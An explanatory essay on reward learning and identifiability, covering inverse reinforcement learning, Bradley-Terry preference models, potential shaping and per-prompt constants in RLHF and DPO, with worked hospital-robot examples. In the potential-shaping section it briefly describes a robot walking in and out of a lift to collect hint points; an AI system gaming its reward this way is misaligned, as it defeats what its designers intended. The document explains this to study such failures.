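# Can larger demonstration and preference datasets identify an intended reward function?

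## What does it mean to infer a reward function from data?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an AI system does or brings about, with higher numbers for better results. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries out actions, receives these numbers and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In chess, the rule can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most tasks people would like to give a machine have no such simple rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. An engineer can write a simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings, but the robot may maximise the formula without doing what anyone wanted.

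Engineers therefore often infer the reward function from data about people, mainly demonstrations and preference comparisons. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions (a trajectory) from someone doing the task. A preference comparison records which of two trajectories, or two written responses, a person preferred. The learned reward is the function an algorithm infers from these records. The intended reward is the function that scores outcomes the way the designers or users want. Whether a larger dataset brings the learned reward closer to the intended one depends on why they differ.

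### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. For a robot that carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward, the states are the places where it can be, and the actions are the moves it can make in each place. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so how the robot reached a corridor has no effect on where it can go from there. The reward is a number for each step, such as −1 for every move, with an extra 10 for the move that reaches the ward.

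The return is the total reward along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has two routes. The corridor takes two moves, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The lobby route takes three, for a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9, or about 5.4. If a trolley blocks the corridor exit one time in ten and makes the robot waste a move, the corridor's expected return drops to about 6.9, which is still higher than the lobby's.

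A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The transitions describe how the world works, while the reward describes what is worth doing in it, and small changes to the reward can reverse the behaviour. For example, if patients sleep beside the corridor and the hospital adds a penalty of 4 for entering it, the lobby becomes the best route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses this model to survey both the machine-learning work on inferring rewards and a parallel tradition in economics.

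### From demonstrations to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward to learn behaviour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, supplied three algorithms, including one for the realistic case in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. They also noted that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which remains a difficulty in the field.

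*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the data as a list of triples (state, action, next state) with the rewards missing. One example is a record of doctors' treatment decisions, from which a researcher might hope to recover how the doctors weigh risk against benefit. Another is a set of recordings of expert helicopter pilots.

To infer a reward from a log, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward produces their actions. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator always takes the best action. Real people in the same situation do different things, so many methods instead assume that the probability of an action grows exponentially with the return the person can expect from it. Under that assumption, a porter who shares the robot's reward (7.1 for the corridor, 5.4 for the lobby) takes the corridor on about 85% of trips.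 Economists derived the same rule by supposing that people have reasons an observer cannot see. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts cannot be distinguished using any log of states and actions.

The algorithm then searches for a reward function that fits the log. It proposes one, works out the behaviour that would result, compares that behaviour with the log, and adjusts the proposal until the match stops improving. If the log shows porters using the corridor on only half their trips, and the proposed reward would lead them to use it more often, the next proposal might add a penalty for entering it.

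A reward function still applies when the hospital opens a new wing and the robot has to plan a route nobody has shown it. Copying the porters directly would be easier, but the copied policy would cover only situations like those in the log. Inferring a reward function also works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe how a Google Maps team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and reported route recommendations 16 to 24% better by the team's measure of quality. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application.

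### From comparisons to a reward

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. A person can't easily show a simulated robot with an inhuman body how to do a backflip, but can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues built a system that learns from such judgments through three processes running at the same time. A policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. People watch pairs of one- to two-second clips from those trajectories and pick the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the policy trains on the network's output as though it were the real reward. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. For the standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train on, and each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

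Developers of language models use the same scheme, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two responses to a prompt, and developers train a reward model to score the preferred response higher. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

The usual behavioural model here is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one option a logistic function of the difference in reward:

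P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

R(A) is the reward of response A or, for a clip, the sum of the rewards along it. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. It would be 0.5 if the rewards were equal and about 0.95 if R(A) were 3 higher than R(B). Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

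Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from people's answers. Each comparison adds a loss of minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's answer. In the example, an answer of A adds 0.31 and an answer of B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting reward difference is ln(73/27), or about 1.

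### Sampling error and ambiguity

Another hundred raters might have split 68 to 32, and the fitted difference would then have been 0.75. This variation is sampling error, which comes from having finitely many examples. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the dataset's size. The proportion of 0.73 has a standard error of about four percentage points with 100 answers and less than half a point with 10,000. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a long line of work showing that the standard fitting method recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model.

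Ambiguity is a different problem, as an example without rewards shows. Suppose that x is 3 and y is 4, and that an instrument measures only their sum, with a typical error of 1 on each reading. The average is accurate to about 0.1 after 100 readings and to about 0.001 after a million. The observer then knows the sum precisely but knows nothing about x, because (3, 4) and (−100, 107) fit the readings equally well. Another million readings would only make the estimate of the sum more precise, while a single rough measurement of x alone would determine both numbers to within about 1.

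Suppose the observer's software chooses an answer by splitting the sum evenly, so it reports x = 3.5. It gives 3.5 on the first half-million readings and again on the second, which looks like confirmation. Repeating a fit on fresh data tends to reveal sampling error, because the answers vary, but it doesn't reveal ambiguity, because the software uses the same rule to choose among equally good answers and gets the same one each time. A larger dataset only makes that answer more precise.

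Econometricians have long kept these two problems apart. They first ask what they could learn from an unlimited sample, which is the question of identification, and then how much less they can learn from a finite one. The same order suits rewards. A data source is the whole process that generates the data, including who acts or judges, in which environment, and what they get to see. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a data source as a function from the true reward function to data, or to a probability distribution over data. The reward is identifiable if no two reward functions lead to the same output, in which case enough data will determine it. If several reward functions lead to the same output, they form the ambiguity of that source, and the reward is only partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022),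 in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, borrow the term "partial identifiability" from statistics and stress that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

The Bradley-Terry formula contains a small case of this. If we add 100 to both R(A) and R(B), the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73, so no number of comparisons can reveal the 100. Christiano and colleagues encountered this in practice and normalized their learned rewards to have an average of zero. The unknown constant doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which of two responses is better, just as the observer who needs only x + y doesn't need to know x.

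*ResponseRank* (2025) explains that, for a fixed list of items, even reward differences are identifiable only when chains of comparisons connect the items. If raters compare poems only with poems and legal letters only with legal letters, the dataset can grow indefinitely without showing how a good poem ranks against a mediocre letter. Adding a batch of mixed pairs would start to resolve this.

### What "intended" adds

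So far, the "true" reward has meant the function that generated the data. The intended reward depends on what people want, and the data are only evidence of that. A porter's log is evidence of what one porter was trying to do on particular shifts in one building, and a comparison is evidence of which clip looked better to a rater. Even a reward model that predicted every rater's answer perfectly would still be a model of those answers, which can be mistaken. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point when it calls the reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

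*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. In one example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for this and checks it on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later comes to a patch of lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her function contains no penalty for it, and the robot drives in. The robot had Alice's full function and did not have to infer it from a finite sample, but the function was still wrong because what she wrote and what she wanted differ on terrain that her maps did not contain.

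Their remedy is to treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that Alice probably chose a function that leads to behaviour she would consider good on the maps she had in mind. They then use Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over the rewards she might have intended. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same driving on her maps, so her choice gives no reason to favour either, and a cautious robot avoids the lava.

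One of their approximations treats Alice's function as a set of demonstrations on the training maps, with a single number, β, setting how many. The more the robot trusts Alice as a designer, the more demonstrations her function counts as. But no route on those maps touches lava, so the penalty for lava has no effect on the calculation, whatever the value of β. Unless something else links lava to terrain the robot already knows, adding more of these demonstrations doesn't change its uncertainty about lava.

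## Why can more demonstrations from the same source add nothing?

Alice's maps had no lava, but even demonstrations that cover every situation don't identify the reward function. A demonstrator can try every action in every state thousands of times, and the log will still fit reward functions that differ in which of those actions they reward.

The reward affects the demonstrations only through the demonstrator's policy. Many rewards lead to the same policy, so once there are enough demonstrations to reveal the policy, more of them can't narrow down the reward any further.

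### From the log to the policy

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) treats these two steps separately. Suppose a porter works in one building indefinitely and keeps returning to every part of it. An observer can estimate the probability that the porter turns left at the pharmacy door by dividing the number of left turns there by the number of visits. As the log grows, this fraction converges to the true probability. The observer can estimate the transition probabilities in the same way, such as how often a trolley blocks the corridor exit.

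An observer who knows the porter's exact policy and the transitions can use a random number generator to simulate another million trips, and no statistical test could tell them from a million real ones. Further real trips therefore add no information about the reward. The remaining problem is to determine which rewards could have produced that policy, which involves no sampling.

The answer depends on the behavioural model, and Cao and colleagues use the exponential one. Let Q(s, a) be everything that action a promises in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

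Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and v(s) is the value of state s, which is the reward the demonstrator can expect to collect from s onward, including a bonus for varying its actions. The demonstrator takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). A larger λ makes the choices noisier, and with λ near 0 the demonstrator almost always takes the best action. With the bonus included, v(s) = λ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summed over the actions.

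The theorem starts from any policy π that gives every action some probability, and from any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then has π as its policy and v as its value function:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Every reward that produces π has this form. When this reward is substituted into the formula for Q, the future terms cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s). Since v(s) is the same for every action in state s, it shifts their Q-values equally, so the policy is the same for any choice of v.

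In other words, an action that leads to a better state gets an immediate reward that is lower by exactly enough to offset the advantage. Cao and colleagues attribute the whole difficulty to the mixing of immediate and future reward. The demonstrator's choices depend on the sum of the two, so we can't tell from the log how much each contributes to an action's appeal.

### Two rooms

The smallest interesting case has two rooms, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always succeed. The log shows that the demonstrator stays half the time and switches half the time, in both rooms. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1. The logarithm of one half is −0.69, so the formula gives these rewards for three choices of v:

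| Action | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 10, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = −10, v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.69 | 0.31 | −1.69 |
| Switch from A to B | −0.69 | 9.31 | −10.69 |
| Stay in B | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Switch from B to A | −0.69 | −9.69 | 8.31 |

For example, when v(A) is 10, switching from A to B earns −0.69 + 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 9.31, and staying in A earns −0.69 + 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.31.

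With the flat reward of −0.69, every action gives the same reward and the rooms are equally good, so the demonstrator has no reason to favour either action. The reward with v(A) = 10 looks very different but produces the same behaviour. In room A, staying gives a reward of 0.31 and keeps the demonstrator in a room worth 10, which discounting reduces to 9, for a total of 9.31. Switching gives a reward of 9.31 and leads to a room worth 0, so the total is also 9.31. In room B, staying gives −0.69 + 0 and switching gives −9.69 + 9, so both total −0.69. These totals also reproduce the room values, since two options worth 9.31 each give room A a value of ln(2 × exp(9.31)), which is 10, and the same formula gives 0 for room B.

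The middle column appears to give the demonstrator a large reward for leaving A and a large penalty for going back. The right-hand column appears to do the opposite, and the flat reward does neither. Yet every possible log has the same probability under all three. By Bayes' rule, an observer who starts out thinking the flat reward is ten times as likely as either of the others will have exactly the same odds after a billion steps.

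### How much stays free

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy has k probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent. The observer therefore learns n(k − 1) numbers, which leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free, namely the value v(s) for each state.

In the two rooms, the observer learns two numbers about a reward made of four. In a hospital with 500 locations and four moves at each, the reward has 2,000 numbers. The policy determines 1,500 numbers about it, which leaves 500 free. A longer log lets the observer estimate the 1,500 more precisely, but the 500 remain free. One of them is harmless, because raising v by the same amount everywhere only adds a constant to every reward. The other 499 change how actions compare in immediate reward.

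Economists found this result earlier. Kang traces it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar on models of people's choices over time, and says the limit holds "regardless of how rich the data is".

### Choosing an answer by assumption

Algorithms still return a single reward, so something other than the data must determine v. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods based on maximum entropy in effect treat v as a constant, which assumes that the demonstrator is short-sighted. If the constant is zero, the formula becomes r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s), so the more often the demonstrator takes an action in a given state, the higher its reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that fitting rewards of this kind is equivalent to fitting the policy directly. The resulting reward encodes the porter's habits and is no better than a copied policy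 at guiding a robot through a new wing.

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state beforehand. In a well-known study of bus maintenance that Kang describes, the fixed action is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeller treats as known. This is reasonable when the cost is on record. In the two rooms, an observer might assume that the reward for staying is 0 in both. The fitted reward is then 0 for all four actions, even if the demonstrator actually received 9.31 for leaving A. The observer can't detect this mistake from any log, because for any policy there is a reward that fits it and gives the fixed actions 0.

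Some assumptions can be partly tested. Suppose the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the room and not on the action. Staying in A and switching from A then pay the same, so the half-and-half log implies v(A) = v(B), and only the flat reward fits, up to a constant. Under the same assumption, a demonstrator who switches 80% of the time in A must switch 20% of the time in B, because it values being in B more than being in A. A log with 80% switching in both rooms would refute the assumption. The half-and-half log is compatible with it, but is just as compatible with the reward that pays 9.31 for leaving A.

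A known deadline is an exception. If nothing follows the last step, the demonstrator's choice there depends only on the immediate reward. A demonstrator with the 9.31 reward then leaves room A more than 99.9% of the time, while one with the flat reward still leaves half the time. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations with a known deadline can identify the reward up to a constant, if the routes are varied enough and the observer knows the final payoff. The proof also requires the reward to stay the same as the deadline approaches. If it can change from step to step, the reward again has free values, now one for each state at each step.

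### Potential shaping

The change that turns one column of the table into another is called potential shaping, and it comes from a different problem. Engineers often add small rewards as hints so that a system learns faster, such as 2 points for reaching the lift. A robot may then walk in and out of the lift all day collecting points. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known bugs of this kind to hints of the wrong form. The safe form uses a potential Φ, which is a number for each state, and adds to every step from s to s′ the amount

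γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains when it enters a state with high potential and pays when it leaves. Over three steps, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over a long trajectory, γ³ becomes a very high power of γ and the first term approaches zero, so every trajectory that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). Subtracting the same amount from all trajectories with a given start can't change which policy is best.

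This makes hints safe for an engineer who already has the right reward, but an observer trying to infer the reward can't tell whether such a term was added, because the demonstrations would look the same either way. The 9.31 reward is the flat reward with a potential Φ of −10 in room A and 0 in room B, so Φ is Cao and colleagues' v with the sign reversed.

Ng and colleagues also showed that if the transitions could be anything, potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that is sure to leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this still holds when an engineer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the transitions. In one fixed environment, however, other changes to the reward can also leave the demonstrations unchanged, and how many do so depends on how the demonstrator behaves.

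### Perfect and noisy demonstrators

Skalse and colleagues worked out the exact ambiguity for three kinds of demonstrator. Two are noisily rational and follow the exponential rule. They differ only in whether the demonstrator allows for its own later noise when it weighs up the future. For both, the ambiguity consists of potential shaping plus one further change, which arises because Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on where an action leads.

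The trolley in the hospital corridor illustrates this further change. The last move to the ward earns 9 when the way is clear and −1 on the one trip in ten when the trolley blocks it, which averages 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8. A reward of 10 for arriving and −10 for meeting the trolley has the same average. The porter decides before knowing whether the trolley is there, so only the average affects the decision, and an observer can't tell from the log whether the porter finds the trolley a small nuisance or a disaster. If the observer has only trajectories, the reward for anything the porter could never reach can also take any value without changing the data.

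The third kind of demonstrator always acts optimally. Perfect demonstrations can reveal less than noisy ones, for two reasons.

Perfect choices show which action is best but not by how much. If λ is 1, a noisy porter who takes the corridor on 85% of trips reveals that its return is about 1.7 higher than the lobby's (ln(85/15) ≈ 1.7). A perfect porter takes the corridor every time, whether the difference is 1.7 or 170. In Skalse and colleagues' theorem, the observer may pick any value function but must then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly those values and all other actions fall short, by any amount. With a single best action in each state, a perfect demonstrator supplies only inequalities, while a noisy one supplies n(k − 1) equations. Even this result assumes that a demonstrator with several equally good actions uses all of them. Without that assumption, a reward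 of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

A perfect demonstrator also avoids bad states. Suppose one starts in room A, where staying gives a reward of 1 per step, and never leaves. The log repeats a single entry forever. Staying in room B might give slightly less reward than staying in A, or it might give -1,000 per step. It might also give 100 per step, which would make being in B worth 1,000, and the demonstrator would still stay in A as long as the reward for moving from A to B was below -890. The log limits the reward for moving to B, but the reward for staying there can be almost anything.

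A noisy demonstrator sometimes enters B, and its behaviour there is evidence about B's reward. If it always leaves at once, staying must have a low reward, and if it lingers, the reward can't be so low. But a perfect demonstrator never enters many of the states that a designer most wants the reward to penalise.

The advantage of noise depends on knowing λ. Doubling λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so we can't tell from the log alone whether a demonstrator is careful with little at stake or careless with a lot at stake. The advantage also assumes unlimited data. With λ at 1, an action whose return is 20 lower than the best one comes up about twice in a billion visits, so a log of any realistic length probably won't contain it.

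### What more demonstrations do improve

Within these limits, a larger log still reduces error, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate how quickly. They consider rewards that are weighted sums of features chosen in advance, such as the length of a route or the number of doors on it, so learning the reward means learning the weights. They prove that two errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of demonstrated trajectories. The first is the squared error in the weights, which counts a weight more heavily if it has more effect on behaviour. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution of trajectories and the learned system's, minus the divergence that would remain even with the best reward of this form.

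Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning bounded the error in fitting the demonstrations in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. With a hundred times as much data, those bounds shrink by a factor of 10, while the new one shrinks by a factor of 100. With ten features, λ = 1 and predictable transitions, the expected squared error in the weights is about 10/n if the demonstrator follows a reward of the assumed form, or 0.01 after 1,000 trajectories and 0.0001 after 100,000.

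In that setting, no algorithm can improve on the rate, because each demonstration contains limited information. The lower bound holds even if the true weights are known in advance to within an arbitrarily small region. With enough trajectories, the squared error is still at least a constant times the number of features divided by n, with probability at least one half.

The guarantee also covers demonstrators who don't follow any reward of the assumed form. In that case, the estimate approaches the weights that best fit the demonstrator's behaviour, which may not be weights that anyone intended.

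However, the rate for the weights applies only to weights that the demonstrations can identify. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that any change to the weights would change the demonstrator's trajectories. They note that if this fails, the analysis still works for the combinations of weights that do affect the trajectories. They also prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories, and so can't be told apart from demonstrations, exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes in situations that the demonstrator has no chance of encountering. Their theorem extends to continuous quantities, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, while Cao and colleagues' theorem covers finite sets of states and actions.

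Suppose the features include steps on carpet and steps past sleeping patients, and this hospital has carpet only where patients sleep. If the porters behave as though each such step carried a penalty of 4, the log is consistent with a penalty of 4 for carpet and none for passing sleeping patients, the reverse, or any split between them. A thousand more trips would make the estimate of the total more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the porters dislike carpet or are trying not to wake anyone.

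## Do preference comparisons reveal more than demonstrations?

In the two-room example, no number of demonstrations could reveal whether moving from A to B earns −0.69 or 9.31. A preference comparison can reveal this because the labeller (the person making the comparison) can judge that one step and ignore whatever follows it.

How much comparisons reveal depends on what labellers compare and what kinds of mistakes they make. We can find the upper limit by assuming the labeller sees everything that happens and judges only by total reward. Real labellers miss things, disagree with each other and err in other ways.

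### Short clips

Even this ideal labeller can be noisy, sometimes preferring the clip with the lower return when the two returns are close. Skalse and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, but multiply the difference between the two clips' returns, G₁ − G₂, by a number β that represents the labeller's consistency. A larger β means fewer mistakes.

Suppose the labeller compares the step from A to B with an empty clip, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. With β at 1, the labeller prefers the step one time in three if its reward is −0.69. If its reward is 9.31, the labeller prefers it every time except about once in 11,000. An observer who knows β can run the formula backwards to get the reward:

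R = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P))

A probability of one third gives ln(0.5), which is −0.69.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the labeller compares every pair of clips that can occur, however short, then unlimited noisy comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. Two reward functions R and R′ produce the same choice probabilities exactly when R(s, a, s′) = R′(s, a, s′) for every possible transition. Comparisons can therefore distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, or that differ but have the same average over chance events. The porters' log was compatible with a reward of either −1 or −10 for meeting the trolley. A labeller who compares a step blocked by the trolley with an ordinary step, which earns −1, picks the blocked step half the time if its reward is −1, but only about once in 8,100 comparisons if its reward is −10.

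The theorem depends on a very flexible choice of clips, including an empty one. Few people could say whether one step of a robot is better than no step, and without the empty clip some ambiguity remains. For instance, if all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises every clip's return equally, so the labeller's answers don't change.

### Whole trajectories

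If the labeller sees only complete trajectories from the start, comparisons reveal how much better one trajectory is than another but not how the reward is divided among the steps. Potential shaping then only lowers each return by the starting state's potential, so it is again undetectable if all starting states have the same potential. R and R′ produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ only by this kind of potential shaping and by the rewards of unreachable transitions, which can take any value.

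If every trajectory starts in room A, the reward function that assigns 9.31 to leaving A gives each one a return 10 higher than the flat reward does, so the labeller gives the same answers under both. If some trajectories start in B, the labeller can compare a trajectory from A with one from B. Under the flat reward the two are equally good, while under the other reward the one from A is better by 10.

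Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) conclude in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that an ideal labeller's noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the best policy in the environment where the trajectories arise, even though they don't determine the reward. The comparisons determine all returns up to one added constant, which can't change which policy is best.

### Why noiseless labels can reveal less

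Mistakes in preference comparisons can be informative for the same reason as in demonstrations. A labeller who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the options, while one whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model also reveals how far apart the options are in reward.

Suppose a robot's delivery can end in three ways, and one reward function gives them returns of 2, 1 and 0 while another gives 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so a labeller who makes no mistakes gives the same answers under either. The robot must choose between a route that leads to the middle outcome for certain and one with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. The risky route has an expected return of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 under the first reward function, which is worse than the certain return of 1, and 0.3 × 10 = 3 under the second, which is better. The robot therefore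 cannot learn which route to take from any number of noiseless comparisons between the three outcomes.

With Bradley-Terry noise and β at 1, the labeller prefers the best outcome to the middle one 73% of the time if their returns are 2 and 1, and over 99.9% of the time if they are 10 and 1. Ten labels on this pair are usually enough to tell the two cases apart, because all ten favour the best outcome about 4% of the time in the first case and nearly always in the second.

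Noiseless comparisons can still indirectly reveal the relative sizes of rewards if the environment lets rewards add up in different combinations. Suppose a robot can repeat either of two actions, which earn 1 and 1.9, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the labeller reports a tie with taking the second action once. That tie fixes the ratio between the rewards and leaves only their overall scale unknown. If the robot instead takes one rewarded step and earns nothing afterwards, the comparisons come out the same whether that step earns 1 or 1,000.

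Skalse and colleagues prove two limits on how ambiguous the reward function remains under noiseless comparisons of clips. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the order of the clips. Any reward function R′ that orders the clips the same way as R must also rank individual steps the same way and give zero to the same steps. Formally, for all possible transitions x and y, R′(x) ≤ R′(y) exactly when R(x) ≤ R(y), and R′(x) = 0 exactly when R(x) = 0.

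The result for noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories is only a lower bound on the ambiguity. These comparisons leave open everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories do, plus the scale of the reward function, and in some environments they leave open more.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that only this minimum remains if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the order covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. Two reward functions that agree on this order have returns related by G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b positive. The result can fail if the labeller sees only possible sequences. It fails in a tree-shaped environment, where each sequence of choices leads to its own end state, because the returns at the ends can take any values that keep the order. Writing text has this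 shape, since each sequence of words produces a different text. The theorem therefore doesn't show that noiseless rankings of language-model responses leave only this minimum.

Asking the labeller about gambles would also reveal the relative sizes of the differences between returns. If the labeller is indifferent between the middle delivery and a 50% chance of the best one, with the worst one otherwise, the returns are in the proportions 2, 1, 0. Indifference at a 10% chance would make them 10, 1, 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless preferences between all lotteries over trajectories determine returns up to a positive scale and an added constant (G′ = cG + k with c > 0). This follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem on choice under risk. The reward is then determined except for its scale, potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and the rewards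 of unreachable transitions.

In some environments with chance events, noiseless comparisons of clips don't determine the best policy, but a log of optimal behaviour shows which actions are best in the states it covers. For example, if a porter who always acts optimally has to choose between a route with a certain outcome and a 30% gamble, the porter's choice shows which is better.

### What the extra information depends on

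Inferring the size of a reward difference from label noise requires repeated labels on the same pair, or on pairs similar enough to count as the same. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair of responses. One label can't show whether the labeller would give the same answer 73% or 99.9% of the time. For a pair considered alone, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so the best fit is an infinite difference.

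A reward model learns finite differences in reward by pooling evidence across pairs that it treats as similar. *ResponseRank* attributes some of what reward models learn about strength of preference to such inductive biases, meaning whatever in a learning algorithm determines which of several equally well-fitting hypotheses it selects. A larger dataset helps with this if its pairs really are similar in the relevant way, but the network partly determines which pairs count as similar.

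Large differences between responses are hard to measure even with repeated comparisons, because labellers' mistakes become too rare to count. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one pair of responses differs only by an obvious spelling mistake and another by dangerously wrong medical advice. Labellers choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements about equal importance.

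The observer also needs the right formula for converting preference frequencies into reward differences. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) constructs a case with three outcomes, in which the labeller prefers the best to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these frequencies with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another formula, in which the probability rises linearly with the reward difference and then more slowly, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

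Suppose the system can take the middle outcome for certain or gamble on a 61% chance of the best and a 39% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth about −0.02 under the first set of rewards, which makes it worse than the certain outcome, and 0.005 under the second, which makes it better. (The paper swaps the 61% and 39%, which would make the gamble worse in both cases.) The margins are small, but even unlimited data on these three pairs wouldn't settle the choice.

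Even with the right formula, the observer can't separate the labeller's consistency, β, from the scale of the reward, just as with a demonstrator's λ. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the data unchanged. Skalse and colleagues' theorems for noisy comparisons assume that the observer knows β. The scale doesn't matter for choosing the best policy as long as β is the same for every comparison. But if labellers are more consistent about spelling than about medicine, a model that assumes a single β will exaggerate the importance of spelling.

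### Comparisons within one prompt

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and the response is the trajectory. Labellers normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so they never compare trajectories with different starts. Each prompt x can then have its own unknown constant C(x), which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula just as the added 100 did earlier:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

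Here y is a response to the prompt. A dataset with 100,000 prompts leaves 100,000 constants undetermined, and adding another 100,000 prompts adds 100,000 more. A neural network still assigns definite scores, but its inductive bias determines the constants, not the data.

This is harmless when the system only has to choose between responses to one prompt. It is also harmless in the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The best policy then has the form

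π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ)

where π₀ is the original model and τ is the weight of the penalty. Adding C(x) multiplies the right-hand side by exp(C(x)/τ) for every response to x, and the factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this fact to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It writes the reward in terms of the policy, which leaves one unknown term per prompt, and that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The same paper warns that the constants can still affect training with a separate reward model, because poorly chosen ones can make the updates noisy and learning unstable.

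The scale of the reward affects the result here, since doubling r has the same effect as halving τ. If labellers are twice as consistent as assumed, the learned rewards are twice as large and training moves the language model further from π₀ than intended.

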